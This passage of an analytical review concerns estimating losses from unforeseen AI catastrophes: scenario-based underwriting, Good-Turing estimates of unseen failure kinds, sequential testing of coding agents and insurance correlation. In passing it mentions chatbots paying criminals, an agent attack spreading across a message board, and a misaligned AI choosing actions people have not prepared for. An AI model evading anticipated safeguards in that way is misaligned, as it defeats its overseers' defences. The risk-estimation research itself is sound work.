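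Relying on voluntary promises to search for unlisted risks also gives companies a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises 500 hours of open-ended testing and completes 300 could be fined, while one that never mentioned such testing would not violate its framework by skipping it. Legislators who want companies to search for unlisted risks would do better to require it of all large developers than to penalise only those that volunteer.

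## Estimating losses from events nobody has yet described

A company that finds a new danger has to decide how much to spend on it, and with a catastrophe there are usually no past losses to go by. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to estimate losses without that record. One group of people writes detailed stories about catastrophes that have never happened, and a second group estimates how often each would happen and what it would cost. The method can turn some unknown risks into speculative ones and put numbers on those, but it can't price an event that nobody has described.

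Carpenter and colleagues want to overcome two obstacles. The first is that analysts cannot list every possible AI catastrophe. The second is what the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the assumption that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened. Suppose a town has measured its river for 99 years and builds a wall exactly as high as the worst flood. Even if the climate never changes, there is a 50% chance of a higher flood in the next 99 years, because the highest of the 198 yearly peaks is equally likely to fall in either half. With AI, the worst possible harm may also grow over time.

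### How the procedure works

The precedent is US terrorism insurance, in which insurers have to estimate their losses from a new hypothetical attack each year, as a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues suggest a cycle of six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes one scenario.
2. Underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely the scenario is over a given period and how much it would cost.
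3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the figures for real and imagined events.
5. It publishes the scenario and the revised figures.
6. It writes a new scenario, and the cycle starts again.

Regulators or company directors can then use the combined figures in their decisions.

A scenario has to describe who does what, in what order and under what conditions. It should also include a turning point where a different decision would have prevented the loss. For the retailer whose chatbot pays a criminal, this might be the decision to let the chatbot make payments without approval. The retailer can restore the approval step even if nobody agrees on how likely the fraud is, so a scenario can be useful even when its numerical estimates are poor.

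Each round costs money, so Carpenter and colleagues would continue as long as the next round is worth more than it costs, counting better estimates, ideas for prevention and the value of keeping options open. They expect the early rounds to help most, because people outside the process may gradually notice some of the same dangers on their own. The rule is hard to apply because someone has to guess the value of a scenario before anyone has written it.

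### The arithmetic

Carpenter and colleagues build on the compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. Events arrive at random at a steady average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The total loss after t years is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events in those years, and each Z is the loss from one event. If λ is the average number of events a year and ξ is the average loss, the expected total is:

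E[X(t)] = λ × t × ξ

They divide the total into losses from observed, imagined and unimagined events. Their "process-knowable risk estimator" (PKRE) adds up the first two. With invented numbers:

| Class of event | Events a year | Average loss | Expected loss a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | 0.2 | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Imagined | 0.02 | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| Unimagined | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

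An analyst who counts only observed events would estimate annual losses of $0.2 billion. The PKRE is $1.2 billion, six times as much. Neither figure limits the loss in the third row, which could be close to zero or larger than the other two combined.

Real analysts are rarely so narrow, so Carpenter and colleagues also consider one who picks up a share π of the imagined risk without any formal exercise. Her estimate falls short of the PKRE by:

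(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Here λ is the rate of imagined events and ξ is their average loss. If she identifies 30% of the risk, her estimate is $0.5 billion, which is $0.7 billion too low.

An expected loss of $1.2 billion a year is an average, and in this example most years would have no loss. There is an 82% chance that a decade passes without any of the imagined events. A government that saved $1.2 billion every year would have $12 billion at the end of the decade, less than a quarter of the cost of one such event.

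The method deliberately covers only sudden, large losses. A slow decline in pupils' writing would not appear in any row.

### Whether the higher estimate is the better one

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the risk, but they measure her error against the PKRE rather than the true risk. The PKRE adds a positive number to the observed losses, so it would exceed her estimate even if that number were badly wrong. Suppose the imagined events really occur once in 500 years, not once in 50. The true figure for the first two rows is then $0.3 billion a year. The analyst who ignored the imagined events underestimates it by $0.1 billion, while the PKRE overestimates it by $0.9 billion.

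They allow for mistakes in the estimated losses but assume that these average out to zero, so the mistakes add noise without making the estimate too high or too low on average. Real underwriters could all err in the same direction.

Underwriters would be slow to learn from experience that their estimates were wrong. If they estimated one event every 50 years, a period without events would have to last about 150 years before its probability under that estimate fell to 5%. By then, the AI systems in the scenario would be long obsolete.

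The observed-only estimate is still not a good one, because it gives every imagined catastrophe a probability of zero. That zero is also a guess, and for some scenarios a much worse one. With the PKRE, readers can at least see which number to dispute.

### How much is still unseen

Carpenter and colleagues do not estimate the third row. Under certain conditions, statisticians can estimate one part of it, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces the idea to research on animals, in which Fisher, Corbet and Williams used counts of rare species to learn about species they had not seen. The book warns that in such work people easily mistake types they haven't observed for types that don't exist, and this warning also applies to lists of AI risks.

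The usual formula is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953:

Chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of events so far, and f₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a retailer's staff sort 100 failures by its chatbot:

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong price | 50 |
| Wrong delivery date | 30 |
| Rude reply | 15 |
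| Five other kinds | 1 each |

Of the 100 recorded failures, five were of kinds that have occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 5%. This is the chance per failure. If one conversation in 1,000 fails, about one conversation in 20,000 will contain a new kind of failure.

The formula works because a new kind of event is, at first, always a kind seen once. A kind with probability p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of staying unseen through n events. Adding up over all kinds, the chance that the next event is new is:

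M = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

*Forking* (2026), a paper on how language models overfit their training data, shows that after n events, the chance that the next one is of a new kind equals the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n + 1 events, divided by n + 1. If the order of the events is random, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to come last, and the last one is new only if its kind appears once.

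The estimate depends on how people define a kind of failure. It would rise from 5% to 55% if the staff counted each of the 50 price errors as a separate kind, and fall to zero if they put every failure under "bad answer". *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes the first problem in its own data, where treating paraphrases as different items raises the estimate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to include situations that a machine-learning system has encountered, but too rarely to handle reliably.

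### Deciding when to stop testing

A developer who recalculates the estimate every day and stops testing as soon as it looks low may have stopped on a day when it was low by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) deal with this by calculating an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

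Their method works like a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that fewer than 10% of sessions will show a new kind of failure. In the simplest version, each session without one multiplies her money by 1.1, and each session with one leaves her with a tenth of it. If the true chance is 10% or more, her money won't grow on average, and she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. So if she reaches $20, the developer has good evidence that the chance is below 10%. She would get there after 32 sessions in a row without a new failure. Li and colleagues average over many sizes of bet and many starting dates, because a gambler who starts with the first session may lose nearly everything while new failures are still common.

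They tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents. A language model checked the sessions for failures, which the researchers grouped into 538 kinds. They drew sessions at random from this collection so that they could compare their upper limit with the true figure. The true chance of a new kind of failure began at about 15% and fell slowly. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance was below 10%.

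That much testing gives only modest reassurance, since almost one session in ten could still bring a surprise. But many of the 538 kinds may be trivial, and a developer who used broader categories could stop much sooner. Automated checking can also reduce the work for people. In another version, an imperfect automatic labeller did most of the checking, which cut the number of sessions that needed a reliable label to 896 but raised the number of sessions to run to 8,943.

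### Why a new model breaks the estimate

All these calculations assume that future events come from the same source as past ones. Li and colleagues can correct for test tasks that differ from real ones if the tester knows how they differ. They also rely on the chance of a new kind of failure only falling while the system is unchanged, because each discovery leaves fewer kinds to find. If that chance could change arbitrarily, they write, the problem would be "hopeless", since testers could learn nothing about the next result from earlier ones.

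A model update can raise the chance that the next failure is of a new kind. Suppose the retailer lets its chatbot make payments after the staff have sorted those 100 failures. The old chatbot could not send money to a criminal, so the old records include no failures of that kind. If a fifth of failures are now of this kind, the chance that the next one is new is at least 20%, while the formula still gives 5%. The retailer would have to start counting again after every important change, and some developers change their models every few weeks.

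Users also change what they ask for, and agents can influence one another. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's discovery reached hundreds of others through a message board, so their failures were not independent. Li and colleagues leave groups of interacting agents to future research.

The formula works poorly for catastrophes because there are too few of them. Three disasters of three different kinds give an estimate of 3 / 3, or 100%, and no disasters give 0 / 0, which is undefined.

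Even a good estimate of the chance of a surprise would not show how much damage it could do. If one conversation in 20,000 produces a new kind of failure and the average damage is $100, the expected loss is half a cent per conversation. If the average damage is $1 billion, the expected loss is $50,000 per conversation. Li and colleagues accept that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected loss if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited harm.

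### Stories that seem too likely

Because the Good-Turing estimate can't fill in the third row, the case for dark speculation rests mainly on the second, where people estimate the numbers after reading stories. A detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one, even though each added condition makes it less likely. Suppose the chance of a serious cloud outage in a given year is 2%. If AI agents cause a quarter of such outages, and a tenth of those fall on the busiest shopping day, the chance of the complete story is 0.05%. An underwriter impressed by the details may still estimate it at 2%.

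The underwriter who correctly answers 0.05% could still lead a decision-maker to dismiss the whole danger because one version of it is so unlikely, even though hundreds of other versions would do similar damage. To fill in the table, somebody has to estimate the rate for the whole class and make sure no two classes overlap. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much detail an underwriter needs to do this.

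One proposal for estimating these losses has writers describe possible events and underwriters judge how likely they are. A "red line event" in this proposal is one whose expected loss would lead a regulator to ban or delay AI. If both the writers and the underwriters are too anxious, the process could produce a ban that the facts don't justify, and this is more likely in the early rounds. The proposal keeps the two jobs separate to reduce this risk. The writers can be as gloomy as they like because the underwriters are free to judge a terrible scenario almost impossible.

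In the model, this works because Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' mistakes about the rate shrink as the imagined disaster gets larger. They offer no evidence for this, and one could just as well expect the mistakes to grow, since the largest disasters have the fewest precedents. Experts have also misjudged dangers that were far easier to study. They expected language models to more than double novices' success in the 2025 laboratory trial, but this did not happen, and forecasters underestimated progress on hacking problems that same year.

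### Underwriters with little data

Insurers normally set prices from past claims. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* says that the market cannot currently offer liability cover for extreme AI catastrophes, partly because there is no stable record of past damage. Where records exist, they go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the length of tasks agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a two-year-old claim dates from when agents could complete tasks only 1/64 as long as they can now.

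Underwriters may also be too relaxed about AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. "Adequate" and "mature" are different standards, so the surveys don't prove that the underwriters were wrong, but they make it harder to assume that underwriters will correct underestimates of risk as well as overestimates.

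Many losses could also come at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 100 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. Its expected loss is $10 million whether or not the businesses' losses are independent. If they are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than a handful of claims. If they all come from one fault in a shared model, there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion bill, which would bankrupt an insurer that had $100 million in reserve, enough for the independent losses.

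Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model treats catastrophes as independent. In reality, one successful attack may lead to others, or a power failure may disrupt banks. They argue that speculation would still improve the estimate and that others can modify the model to include such links. They are probably right about the method in general, but the modified model would require estimates of how strongly the events are linked, and underwriters have even less data on that.

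Trout and colleagues suggest substitutes for a history of claims. Insurers could use the results of performance tests to set prices, much as cyber insurers can use the results of attempted break-ins, and could share their records of incidents. They think the industry could provide cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if it cooperates. For the largest risks, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, they look beyond ordinary insurance to government guarantees, catastrophe bonds and possibly a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers it covers.

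### Keeping writers and underwriters apart

The independence assumed in a model is hard to maintain in an institution. Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to work separately, but they also want each group's work to inform the other's over time. After a few rounds, the writers will know which stories the underwriters take seriously and may write more of those. The underwriters will have read the published figures from earlier rounds and may avoid giving very different ones. Both groups may also rely on the same few experts, or ask the same language model for help.

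The stories can be biased. Writers may stick to events that resemble earlier ones, or to dangers from their own field. Carpenter and colleagues reply that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it keeps producing new scenarios, and they recommend varied teams and outside checks. This is a good argument for listing more scenarios, but a less convincing defence of the total, because a team that writes ten stories about hacking and none about medicine could mislead decision-makers about where the danger is.

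Publishing the scenarios is risky because criminals can read them too. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions people have prepared for and choose one they have not imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, though this would make it harder for outsiders to spot mistakes.

### The proposal for a government exercise

In August 2026 the method's lead author co-wrote a more practical proposal, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026), which asks the US government to run a yearly exercise for AI like the one for terrorism. According to the proposal, war games about AI already exist, but nobody regularly has actuaries estimate the losses. So dark speculation had still not had a real trial on AI.

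The terrorism exercise shows that such exercises are at least feasible to administer. The US Treasury has run it 11 times. Taking part has been compulsory for all but the smallest insurers since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. Scenario exercises at Lloyd's involved 57 firms in 2023, while the Treasury's involved an estimated 700 or more in 2017. The whole terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year, which would be very little to spend on an AI version if it led to even one useful safeguard.

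The essay also responds to the worry that AI disasters could be too large and too unpredictable for such an exercise. Some of the damage would be familiar whatever caused it. An insurer that can estimate the cost of a week without cloud computing can do so whether the outage began with a bomb or an AI agent. Terrorism insurance, which people thought was impossible in autumn 2001, is now a thriving market. That market depends partly on a government promise to share extreme losses, so its success doesn't show that private insurers learned to predict attacks.

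The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, doubts that the terrorism programme is a good model even for cyber risk. In a May 2026 comment to the Treasury, it argued that the programme was not designed for the specific characteristics of cyber risk and called for a separate federal scheme. Its objection is mainly about how to share the cost of insured losses, so it is a weaker argument against copying the yearly scenarios.

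A more serious gap between the precedent and the proposal is that insurers in the terrorism exercise mainly estimate what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. Eleven rounds of the exercise are therefore evidence that insurers can estimate damage on request, but hardly any evidence that they can estimate rates. Carpenter and colleagues' proposal depends on judging likelihood, because they expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears about AI by giving implausible disasters little weight. In the invented example, changing the rate from once in 50 years to once in 500 cut the expected loss from imagined events from $1 billion to $0.1 billion a year for the same story and damage.

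A trial for AI would have to collect both numbers. It could also include smaller events, such as chatbot fraud or day-long outages, that happen often enough for somebody to check the underwriters' estimates within a few years. Poor estimates of small events would be a good reason to distrust the same underwriters on catastrophes, though good estimates wouldn't prove that they can judge one.
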